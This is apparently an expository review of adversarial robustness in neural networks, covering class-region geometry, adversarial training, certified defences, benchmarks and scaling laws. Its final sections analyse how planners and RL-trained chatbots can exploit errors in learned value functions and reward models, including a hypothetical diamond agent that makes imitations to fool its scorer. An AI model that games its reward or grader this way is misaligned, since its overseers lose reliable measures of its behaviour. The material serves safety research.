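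These experiments tested how changing robustness affects superposition. Gorton and Lewis had no way to test the reverse in a real network. Their result also fits the account by Ilyas and colleagues, because if adversarial training makes a network drop fragile features, it has fewer features left to store. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, calls the primary-cause claim a "broader interpretation" and notes that it comes from a workshop-track preprint.

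### The dimension of class regions

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, most of which resemble no photograph. For CIFAR-10, they defined a class region as all possible images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample from this region, they started with a random noise image and followed the gradient that raises the class probability, stopping as soon as it passed 0.9.

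They measured the dimension of each set of samples mainly by its participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The participation ratio of a set of samples equals k when the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others. For an ordinary network with 94.8% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, each class region had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class, the ratio was about 10. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave a dimension of at least 500 for the network's regions and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50's regions had more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs.

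Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a region extends so widely through image space that every image is close to it. Their model treats the region as a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions and a random centre in a D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random points differ by an average squared amount of 1/6 in each coordinate. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no extent, the point has to cover the whole difference. In the other d directions, it starts about √(d/6) from the centre and only has to come within R.

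With radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance for a 10-dimensional ellipsoid is about 510, almost the same as the squared distance between two random points. At full dimension, the formula gives about 11, although the paper reports about 50. Even 11 corresponds to a distance of 3.3. Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, and its accuracy fell to 4.5% under attacks with an ℓ2 budget of only 0.25. The ellipsoid model therefore illustrates how dimension could affect distance, but it doesn't reproduce the small distances at which attacks succeed.

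The main evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. More robust networks had class regions with fewer dimensions, down to a participation ratio of about 250 for the most robust. Their regions were also farther from random noise, with squared distances of up to about 600, compared with nearly zero for the least robust networks. For the truck class, the researchers also started from photographs instead of noise and found slightly shorter distances that followed the same pattern. Most samples from the regions looked like noise. Only the most robust networks produced recognisable animals, and only for the classes with the fewest dimensions, such as a deer from a region with a participation ratio of 80.

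As a control, Salvatore and colleagues looked for images that CLIP matched to a text prompt far more strongly than it matches typical photographs to their descriptions. For prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom", these images had a participation ratio above 135,000. A string of random letters gave about the same result, so the high dimension has little to do with the concept in the prompt.

A high dimension doesn't imply a large volume, however. In the formula, shrinking R to 1 puts a full-dimensional ellipsoid at a squared distance of about 468, nearly as far away as a 10-dimensional one. The ten CIFAR-10 regions can't overlap, because no image can have two classes with probabilities above 0.9. On average, each region therefore fills at most a tenth of the cube. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that dimension alone doesn't determine distance.

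Robustness also cannot require class regions to be strictly low-dimensional, because a robust classifier gives the same label to every image within the perturbation budget of a photograph, and those images vary in all 3,072 directions. People also recognise a cat through faint noise of any pattern. The figure of 10 dimensions describes existing photographs, not the much larger set of images that a person would accept as a cat.

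The sampling method may also produce part of the correlation. Random noise varies equally in every direction. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, the samples are still almost pure noise and their participation ratio is close to the maximum. The noise has to change much more before a robust network becomes confident, so the samples keep less of the original variation. The short distances and high dimensions might then be two measurements of the same fragility. Sampling each region from several starting distributions would help settle this.

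### Which explanations fit together

Boundary tilting and fragile features can describe the same classifier. Suppose two equally common classes have averages of +1 and −1 on one measurement, with a standard deviation of 1. On a second, independent measurement, their averages are +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If both measurements are normally distributed, the first alone gives 84% accuracy and the second alone gives 98%. The most accurate classifier uses both but gives the second 40 times as much weight, for an accuracy of 98.7%. Its weight vector is about 83 degrees from the line joining the class averages, and each average is only 0.125 from the boundary, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses only the first measurement. The boundary tilts because the low-variance measurement is informative, without any overfitting.

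Ilyas and colleagues proved a related result for normally distributed classes. In this setting, a classifier is vulnerable to ℓ2 changes because ordinary distance doesn't match the distances that matter for classification. Adversarial training makes the classifier less sensitive to directions in which the data vary little.

The relabelling experiment can distinguish this kind of tilt from one caused by overfitting. A perturbation shouldn't teach a new network to recognise fresh photographs if it only exploits accidents of the training sample or follows directions in which real images never vary. The CIFAR-10 perturbations did teach a new network and Nakkiran's did not, so both kinds of adversarial example exist. The accuracies don't show what share of ordinary attacks belongs to each kind.

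Near-linearity is compatible with all of this, since it explains how small input changes add up but not why the network learns the weights it does. To test the role of the data, Ilyas and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set gave 85.4% accuracy on clean images and 21.9% under attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.3% and 0%, and on a control set built from an ordinary network's features it gave 87.7% and 0%. Changing only the data made the network more robust, so the architecture and training method can't be the whole cause of its fragility.

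Separately trained networks share adversarial examples, so an attack on one can fool another. The weakness that Bartlett and colleagues proved for random networks does not explain this, because two networks with independent random weights have almost unrelated gradients. The sharing suggests that trained networks get part of their fragility from the data they have in common.

Feature sharing can add errors even when the data contain no misleading pattern. In the four-class example, the evidence is perfectly reliable, and the network fails only because it has too few dimensions. Varying a layer's width while keeping the data fixed would therefore distinguish errors caused by feature sharing from those caused by fragile features, provided accuracy on clean inputs stayed the same.

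## Training and certifying classifiers against perturbations

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked images with their correct labels. This makes patterns that an attacker can reverse much less useful for reducing the training loss.

### A minimum over a maximum

Mądry and colleagues stated the goal of adversarial training in 2017 as

minimise over θ: E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

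Here θ stands for the network's parameters, δ is any change within the budget, and the average runs over labelled images (x, y). The attacker's problem sits inside the defender's, so every training step has to begin with an attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used the following procedure for CIFAR-10:

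1. Take a batch of labelled images and add a random change within the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 to each.
2. With the parameters fixed, take ten PGD steps of size 2/255 to raise the loss.
3. With the images fixed, adjust the parameters to lower the loss, keeping the original labels.

Adversarial training updates a network's parameters using the gradient of the loss on attacked images. This works because, at the worst perturbation of an image, a small change in the parameters affects the maximum loss exactly as it affects the loss on that attacked image. But projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack used to search for this perturbation, only approximates the maximum, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network makes no errors within the perturbation budget. The TRADES loss function also covers the unaltered images, and a weight sets the balance between them and the attacked images.

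With the ten attack steps, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The factor is below ten partly because an attack step doesn't compute gradients for the parameters.

Adversarially trained networks are also less confident. Salvatore and colleagues report that robust networks give the right class a probability of 60–70% on the CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more.

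Training against one kind of change can make a network worse at handling another. Croce and colleagues show this with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, compared with 22.0% to 38.8% for three networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Averaged over many types of corruption, however, adversarial training helps.

### Why robustness takes more data and larger networks

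Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that learning a robust classifier can take far more data than learning an accurate one. In a small version of their setting, each point has 10,000 coordinates. The coordinates' averages follow a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s in the first class, and every sign is reversed in the second. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5 hides the pattern. The learner reverses the signs of the second-class examples, averages all the examples and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

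With a single training example, each weight is ±1 plus noise five times as large. On a new point, the effects of the noise mostly cancel over 10,000 coordinates, so the classifier is right more than 99.99% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can shift the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, in which the noise doesn't cancel. This shift is about 20,000, twice the average score of 10,000, so nearly every attack succeeds. Averaging ten examples shrinks the noise in the weights, which reduces the attacker's shift to about 7,500, and the classifier withstands more than 99% of attacks.

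Schmidt and colleagues studied a setting where the noise grows with the dimension and one training example is enough for ordinary accuracy. They proved that the number of examples any learning method needs for robustness in this setting grows roughly with the square root of the dimension.

Real images follow the same pattern. In the table of models that Croce and colleagues maintain, one team trained the same large architecture with and without extra images, and the extra images raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57.1% to 65.9%. Another team trained four sizes of network with generated images, and robust accuracy rose from 56.7% for the smallest to 60.7%, 64.2% and 64.6% for the larger ones.

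The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives the usual explanation for the effect of size. An ordinary classifier only has to separate points, but a robust one has to separate a whole region around each point, which takes a more complicated decision boundary.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended models with undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture. The defended models were less accurate on unaltered images, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets, 3.5 on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 budgets, 8.5 on ImageNet, and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons use a similar architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

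Some of this loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. In the last section's example with two measurements, the best classifier relied mainly on the fragile measurement and was 98.7% accurate, compared with 84% for the robust measurement alone. If an attacker can reverse the fragile measurement, no classifier can be both robust and 98.7% accurate.

No one has proved that photographs are like this, and several facts suggest that much of the loss in ordinary accuracy comes from limited data and imperfect methods. People recognise photographs accurately, with or without faint changes. The extra images that raised robust accuracy to 65.9% also raised ordinary accuracy, from 85.3% to 91.1%. One defence that mixes the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one reaches 69.7% robust accuracy and 95.2% ordinary accuracy, compared with 94.8% ordinary accuracy for the undefended network in the same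 table.

That undefended network is a weak standard, though, since the best undefended networks reach 99.5% accuracy. Bunzel counts only two defended models that beat their matched baselines, each by about 0.4 percentage points. One baseline is a related architecture, and the other is a network trained with an older recipe. Nobody has yet trained a robust network without giving up some of the accuracy that current methods can achieve.

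### Defences that hid the gradients

Many other defences made attacks fail but left misclassified inputs as close to the original images as before. The 2018 paper *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven depended on making gradients useless to an attacker. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

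Suppose, for example, that a defender rounds every pixel value to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays at its starting point. The levels are 0.067 apart, and the attacker's budget is 8/255, or 0.031. If pixel values are spread evenly, a change of 0.031 crosses a rounding threshold 47% of the time, and the rounded value then jumps by 0.067. The average change is therefore 0.031, the same as without the defence. Against the linear classifier with 3,072 weights of ±0.01, the attacker can still shift the score by about 0.96 on average.

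Researchers call an attack designed around a particular defence an adaptive attack. If the defence rounds its input, the attacker computes gradients as if the rounding step left the input unchanged. If the defence adds randomness, the attacker averages the gradients over many runs. If the defence is too complicated to differentiate, the attacker can compute the perturbation on an undefended copy of the model and apply it to the defended one.

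Croce and colleagues accept a defence into their RobustBench ranking only if it generally has nonzero gradients, uses no randomness and doesn't run an optimisation procedure on each input. They make an exception for defences with provable guarantees. They also invite adaptive attacks from outside researchers and aim to list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each defence.

This policy appears to have changed which network ranks first. A network using MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features, has a robust accuracy of 75.28% in Bunzel's data, which use AutoAttack results. The table by Croce and colleagues lists what seems to be the same network in second place, with 73.10%. The figure is lower probably because a stronger attack made the network misclassify about 200 more of the 10,000 test images.

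Hidden gradients are still a problem in new defences. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* proposes classifying an image by the distance from its features to a typical point for each class. These points depend partly on the network's initial predictions, so a small change to the input can make them change abruptly. The paper acknowledges that this hides gradients and that a standard test would give "a false sense of security". It therefore runs attacks on several substitutes, including the original network without the new component. This is much better practice than in the testing of the 2018 defences.

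### A certificate from random noise

Randomised smoothing guarantees that no perturbation within a certain distance changes the prediction, whatever attack produces it. It turns any classifier *f* into a new classifier *g*. To classify an image x, *g* makes many copies of x, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value, and returns the class that *f* chooses most often for these copies. A small region near x that *f* misclassifies contains too few of the noisy copies to change the result.

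Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest possible guarantee of this kind. Let p_A be the probability that *f* assigns a noisy copy of x to the winning class A, and p_B the probability for the runner-up, B. An attacker adds a change δ with ℓ2 length r, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The proof finds the worst *f* that is consistent with p_A and p_B:

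1. At any point z, the density of the moved cloud divided by the density of the original cloud is exp((2δ·(z − x) − r²)/(2σ²)). This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it increases in that direction.
2. Class A loses the most votes if *f* answers A only where the ratio is lowest. The worst *f* therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For A to have probability p_A before the attack, this boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x in the direction of δ.
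3. The attack moves the centre of the cloud a distance r towards the boundary, so the probability of A is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).
4. By the same reasoning, the probability of B is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ).

Class A still wins if the first number is larger than the second. That is true for every change shorter than

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, so the certified radius R is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. On a CIFAR-10 image, the noise is about 27.7 long, or about 24 times R.

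The certificate uses the same geometry as the bound for the sphere. With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A, so R is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Setting σ to 1/√n gives noise with a length of about 1, the radius of the inner sphere, and R becomes Φ⁻¹(p_A)/√n. This is the formula for the greatest possible average distance to an error when the error rate is 1 − p_A. A flat boundary is the extreme case for both results, but they limit different distances. If *f* errs on 1% of the noisy copies, a typical noisy copy is at most about 2.33σ from an error of *f*, and the original image is at least 2.33σ from any point where *g* changes its answer. Training can achieve a low error rate in noise, which smoothing converts into a guaranteed distance.

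### What the certificate costs

Cohen and colleagues estimate p_A because nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most likely class and 100,000 more to find a lower limit for p_A that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. They then set p_B to 1 minus that limit. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, they can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ.

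Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a single graphics card. An ordinary prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but *g* gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can cause this by altering an image until the vote is nearly tied, which may take a change slightly smaller than R.

The base network also has to classify noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on them. More noise allows larger certificates but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, their best network for a radius of 0.5 had 67% ordinary accuracy and classified 49% of images correctly with a certificate of at least that radius. For a radius of 3, the best network's figures were 44% and 12%.

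The guarantee is weak for ℓ∞ budgets. Changing each of n pixel values by ε produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of ε√n, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius R covers an ℓ∞ budget of only R/√n. The radius of 1.16 covers about 5/255 on CIFAR-10, which is below the standard 8/255. On ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels, it covers less than one brightness step. Covering the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255 would require a radius of about 6.1, twice the radius at which only 12% of images had certificates.

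A better proof wouldn't remove this limit, because Cohen and colleagues showed that for any perturbation longer than R, *g*'s prediction changes for some *f* with the same p_A and p_B. A stronger ℓ∞ certificate therefore needs more information about *f* or a different kind of noise. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes with other noise distributions, and a series of negative results about smoothing.

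### Benchmark standings and scaling laws

The table shows the highest robust accuracy in Croce and colleagues' model list, by the date of the paper that introduced each model. Both columns use ℓ∞ budgets.

| By the end of | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59.5% | 29.2% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 38.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 38.1% |
| 2022 | 66.6% | 47.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 59.7% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 59.7% |

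Bartoldson and colleagues hold the CIFAR-10 record with a network that also classifies 93.7% of unaltered images correctly. None of the CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel collected for his July 2026 paper were published after 2024.

*MIMIR* (2023) holds the ImageNet record. It first trains a network to fill in hidden parts of images, then applies adversarial training. It leads the next model by 0.12 percentage points, or six of the 5,000 test images, so the two are effectively tied.

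To find out whether more computing power would close the remaining gap on CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images. They fitted the loss under attack with formulas such as

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. In the full version, B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

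The fit implies that N and D should grow at about the same rate, and that the previous record holder's network was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues confirmed this by training a network of 79 million parameters on more images with the same computation. It reached 71.6%, while the earlier network, with 267 million parameters, reached 70.7%. They set their record with a larger network and 500 million training samples, mostly generated images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

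The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of 2024. The record network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion, based on one family of networks and one training method. It is good evidence that scaling up the current method is impractical, but weaker evidence for the exact limit.

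### When the altered image no longer fits its label

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some attacked images no longer matched their labels. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the record network got wrong. On average, the people chose the original label for about 64% of these images, while GPT-4 chose it for 44%. Assuming people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit.

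The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants chose its original label or one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most participants made the same mistake as the network, often because the altered image clearly showed an object of another class. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

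The study is small, and the agreement with the scaling law may be partly a coincidence. People mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of these 2,629 images, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. The images came from an attack on one network, and attacking a more robust network might produce more changes that people notice, which would lower the human score further.

Even so, the result undermines the assumption in most robustness experiments that a change within the budget leaves the true label intact. At the standard CIFAR-10 budget, this assumption seems to fail for about 7% of test images. If a classifier agreed with people about all of those images, its answers would still count as errors on RobustBench, which uses the corrupted-instance definition, though they would be correct under the error-region definition.

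*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes experiments in which Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo looked for perturbations that change how people categorize images. They adversarially trained image classifiers with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10, then used them to compute perturbations with lengths of up to 30. When people viewed the altered images for up to 0.8 seconds, the perturbations changed which category they saw, while random changes of length 30 did not affect their judgements. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130, so an image can be much closer to one that people put in another category than to a typical photograph.

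Viewing time doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Bartoldson and colleagues note that perturbations computed on robust networks can mislead people who have longer to look, although those computed on ordinary networks have fooled people only during brief viewing.

But a length of 30 is a large budget. Spread evenly over a 224×224 image, it changes each value by about 20 brightness steps, five times the ImageNet benchmark's limit of 4. The experiment therefore shows that robust networks can find directions that matter to people, but it does not show that the ImageNet benchmark contains many wrong labels.

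Robust networks do not necessarily see categories as people do. Even the most robust networks tested by Salvatore and colleagues gave confident labels to images that mean nothing to people, and a network could do this while still responding to every change that alters human judgements. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a study of four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and 17 other robust classifiers.

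## Why a learned value function is exposed when a planner maximises it

In every attack so far, a person set out to fool the model, but some AI systems run a similar search against their own components. A value function scores how good states, plans or outputs are, and a planner is any process that searches for the highest-scoring option. Many Go programs use a neural network to rate positions and search through possible moves for positions it rates highly. In chatbot training, a reward model trained on human preferences scores answers, and further training pushes the chatbot towards higher-scoring ones.

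The argument that this arrangement is dangerous has four steps:

1. Developers train the value function on examples, and it becomes accurate on inputs that resemble them.
2. The planner considers a great many options, including some unlike any example, and picks the one with the highest score.
3. An option can score highly because it is good or because the value function overrates it, so picking the highest score favours overrated options as well as good ones.
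4. The wider the search, the larger the overestimates it is likely to find.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* concludes that a function can be almost always right on natural inputs and still be unsafe to maximise with an enormous search. No outside attacker is needed, because a planner searches for high-scoring plans much as projected gradient descent searches for high-loss inputs. The planner does not specifically target errors, but it also has no perturbation budget, so it can pick any plan it can generate.

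### The optimiser's curse

Write an option's score as

U = V + X,

where V is its true value and X is the error. Even if the errors average zero over all options, the error of the highest-scoring option does not. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. Their simplest example, which the reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options with a true value of exactly zero and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three scores is 0.85 on average, so anyone who picks that option and believes its score should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With 30 options the expected disappointment is about 2.0, and with a million it is about 4.9.

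The choice itself does no harm in this example, because all the options are worth the same. Smith and Winkler reported in a 2007 correction that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Errors then have less influence on which option is chosen.

When true values vary, a wider search also finds better options. Suppose that an option's score is the sum of its true value V and an error X, which are independent and both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 1,000 options has an average score of about 4.6, half of it true value and half error. The highest-scoring of a million has an average score of about 6.9, split the same way. On average the score is twice the true value in both cases, but the true value rises from about 2.3 to 3.4.

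Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each score towards the value expected beforehand. In this example it halves every score, which removes the expected disappointment but leaves the ranking unchanged. It can change the choice when some scores are less reliable than others. A score of 3 with an error standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.6, while a score of 2 with an error standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.6. The adjustment requires knowing how large the errors tend to be, and a wide enough search will also find options for which this has been misjudged.

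### Normal and heavy-tailed errors

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the damage from targeting a measure depends heavily on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential function as that value grows. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

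Suppose again that true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and compare two kinds of independent error. The first is normal with a standard deviation of √3. The second is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its size is always at least 1 and exceeds any x above 1 with probability 1/x³. Both have the same mean and standard deviation. The table gives the average true value of the options that score above a threshold.

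| Threshold | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 5.05 | 0.15 |

A planner that accepts only scores above 4 does about equally well whether the errors are normal or heavy-tailed. Raising the threshold to 10 more than doubles the true value when the errors are normal, but eliminates most of the gain when they are heavy-tailed.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier essay by Kwa and Thomas, explains why normal and heavy-tailed errors lead to different results. When errors are normal, a very high score most likely comes from a combination of high value and high error, because an extreme amount of either is disproportionately rare. When errors are heavy-tailed, it most likely comes from a single huge error. In the example, one option in 2,000 has an error above 10, while only about one in 10²³ has a true value above 10.

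Kwa and colleagues proved that both patterns hold in general. As the threshold rises, the average true value falls back to that of a randomly chosen option if the error's tail is heavy enough, and sufficiently heavier than the value's. It grows without limit if the error's tail is lighter than exponential and true value has no upper limit.

They also studied a common safeguard. When developers train a chatbot against a reward model, they usually penalise it for moving away from the original model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

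KL = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q(x) and P(x) are the probabilities of answer x before and after training. With heavy-tailed rewards, a model can raise its average reward as much as it likes while keeping this divergence as small as it likes.

For example, suppose the reward has the heavy-tailed distribution above. Answers with a reward over 1,000 have a probability of 5 in 10 billion and an average reward of 1,500. Raising their total probability to 1% adds about 15 to the average reward, with a divergence of only 0.16. Raising answers with a reward over a million to a total probability of 1 in 100,000 also adds about 15, but with a divergence of 0.0003. If true value is light-tailed, a divergence this small can barely change its average, so nearly all of the gain is error.

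Training might not find such a model, and Kwa and colleagues note that the problem cannot occur if the reward is light-tailed or bounded. The two open reward models they sampled looked mostly light-tailed. The best text they found with a gradient-based search was also too improbable to exploit without a large divergence. Producing it 1% of the time would have required a divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

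Limiting the reward artificially creates another problem. If a stock-trading program's reward stops falling beyond a certain loss, the program receives no further penalty for losing even more.

### Errors that depend on the option

The reassuring result for light-tailed errors assumes that error and value are independent. A reader commenting on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that they are rarely independent, because a measure tends to fail in particular kinds of situation. For example, an expert can usually judge a research proposal well, but perhaps not one that contains extremely clever manipulation.

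Suppose that 999 plans in 1,000 have a true value of 0, and that the value function's errors on them have a standard deviation of 1. The remaining plan is harmful, with a true value of −10, and hard to evaluate, so its error has a standard deviation of 10. All the errors are normally distributed with mean zero. To score above 5, an ordinary plan needs an error of five standard deviations, while a harmful one needs only one and a half. More than 99% of the plans that score above 5 are therefore harmful, compared with 0.1% of plans chosen at random.

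Kwa and colleagues give a milder example. True value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and only options with a value between −1 and 1 have any error. That error is normal and unbiased. As the threshold rises, nearly all the options above it come from this middle group, so the average true value can't grow without limit as it would with independent errors. (They give its limit as 0. It is actually 1, because options near the top of the middle group need slightly smaller errors.)

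A wide search can therefore be unsafe even when the value function's errors are unbiased and have light tails. Developers also need to know that the errors are not concentrated among bad options that are hard to judge.

### What the concentric spheres add

The optimiser's curse models options as random draws. If errors are rare enough, a planner that draws a few thousand options will probably never encounter one. But in the spheres experiment, a search that followed the network's gradient found errors that 20 million random points had missed. Rarity is therefore not enough to protect a planner that searches in a directed way. If it follows the gradient of a score, or keeps improving its best option so far, it might also find errors that random testing would miss.

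The experiment doesn't prove that planners will exploit such errors. In the spheres task every wrong label counts as an error, whereas a planner exploits an error only if it gives a plan the highest score. If a value function rates a worthless plan at 5 and a sound plan at 9, the planner still chooses the sound one. Underrating a good plan can make the planner miss it, but doesn't steer the search towards a bad one.

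The planner must also be able to reach the error. A robot can choose only among its own movements, unlike an attacker on the sphere, who can move to any point. If a value function overrates camera images that contain a precise pattern of pixels, the error does no harm when none of the robot's movements can produce that pattern.

The theorem for the spheres limits the distance from a typical input to the nearest error, but a planner can also exploit errors in plans that resemble nothing in the training data. Nearness matters mainly for safeguards that keep the planner close to familiar plans, since these don't help if familiar plans have errors right beside them. The theorem also assumes a known distribution of inputs, which nobody has for plans.

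### Yudkowsky and Christiano on robust training

A wide search would be much less dangerous if training could remove the exploitable errors. In a 2018 exchange quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human preferences, disagreed about whether training could do this.

Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to produce capable systems whose learned functions contain "weird squiggles", meaning inputs that look typical of the training data but get an answer nobody intended. He doubted that, by the time people were trying to build human-level AI, anyone would have a competitive training method that left no squiggles for a powerful intelligence to find. He thought no feasible amount of extra computing power would remove them. He still supported research on the problem, and said he would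 recommend giving Ian Goodfellow a billion dollars if Goodfellow could use it productively.

Christiano guessed that robustness simply requires a larger network and more data, and that adversarial training would probably work given enough of both. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Larger networks and more data have since raised robust accuracy, as Christiano's view implies. But Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the current method would need an impractical amount of computation to approach its limit even on CIFAR-10, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Both findings concern tiny changes to photographs, and a powerful planner would not be restricted to changes that small.

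In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), Davis cautiously leans towards Christiano's view. He was impressed that perturbations computed on robust networks also change what people see. If people share some of the networks' weak points, he reasons, adversarial examples may be a problem that better methods, and perhaps more computation, can fix, rather than a fundamental flaw in neural networks.

That evidence also comes from searches that start at a photograph and stay fairly close to it. When Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise, even the most robust networks gave confident labels to many images that mean nothing to people. This less encouraging result is more relevant to a planner, which isn't tied to a natural starting point.

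### Whether the planner is an adversary

Some alignment researchers argue that a planner can act as an adversary to its own system's value function even though it has no intent to harm the system. Imagine an agent built to make diamonds, with one network that predicts the consequences of actions, one that proposes actions and one, the value function, that scores the results. The value function can't distinguish diamonds from an imitation that is much easier to make. The imitation never came up in training, so nobody corrected the mistake. Once the agent can make the imitation, plans to do so get far higher scores because they would produce far more objects that the value function counts as diamonds. A planner that can invent a better diamond factory can probably also invent the imitation.

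Opponents reply that this misdescribes how an intelligent agent plans. People follow lines of thought that have worked before, rather than searching every conceivable plan for the one that feels best. Someone who knows that flattery clouds his judgement doesn't hire a flatterer to write his plans. An agent that wants diamonds would investigate how diamonds form, which leads to real ones. It would have no reason to look for flaws in its own scoring, because exploiting them wouldn't get it diamonds.

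On a related view, the problem comes from designs in which one component tries to get the highest possible grade from another. Such an agent cares about the grade, so any trick that raises it serves its purpose. A child who wants her mother to think she is hard-working will eventually discover that her mother is easy to mislead, but that discovery is no use to a child who wants to work hard. Proponents blame the design rather than the complexity of human values, because a powerful enough search could also fool a grader of something as simple as planting flowers. They would train agents to care about the flowers instead of trying to make the grader unbeatable.

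This distinction is useful, and the arithmetic of the optimiser's curse partly supports it. If errors are normal and independent, choosing the best of three sensible plans overestimates the chosen plan's value by at most 0.85 standard deviations on average, an error people routinely tolerate. The serious errors come from very wide searches, so a design that avoids them avoids most of the curse.

It doesn't settle the diamond example, however. If the agent's own concept of a diamond includes the imitation, the agent can make imitations while trying to make diamonds. Searching for the easiest way to make more of them can lead it to imitations even if it never looks for flaws in its scoring. A learned habit of avoiding that search would have to generalise to new situations better than the value function does. Nobody has demonstrated a training method that reliably produces such habits in very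 capable agents.

Taylor et al. (2016) consider a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system failing to think of a particular strategy. An agent that avoids exploits only because it hasn't found them fails this test. An agent that recognises and rejects them could pass, but only if its ability to recognise them is robust.

### Sampling instead of maximising

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* cites Katja Grace's observation that image generators produce realistic faces without leaving out important features such as nostrils. Optimists infer that networks could learn human values just as completely, which might be another way to avoid the problem.

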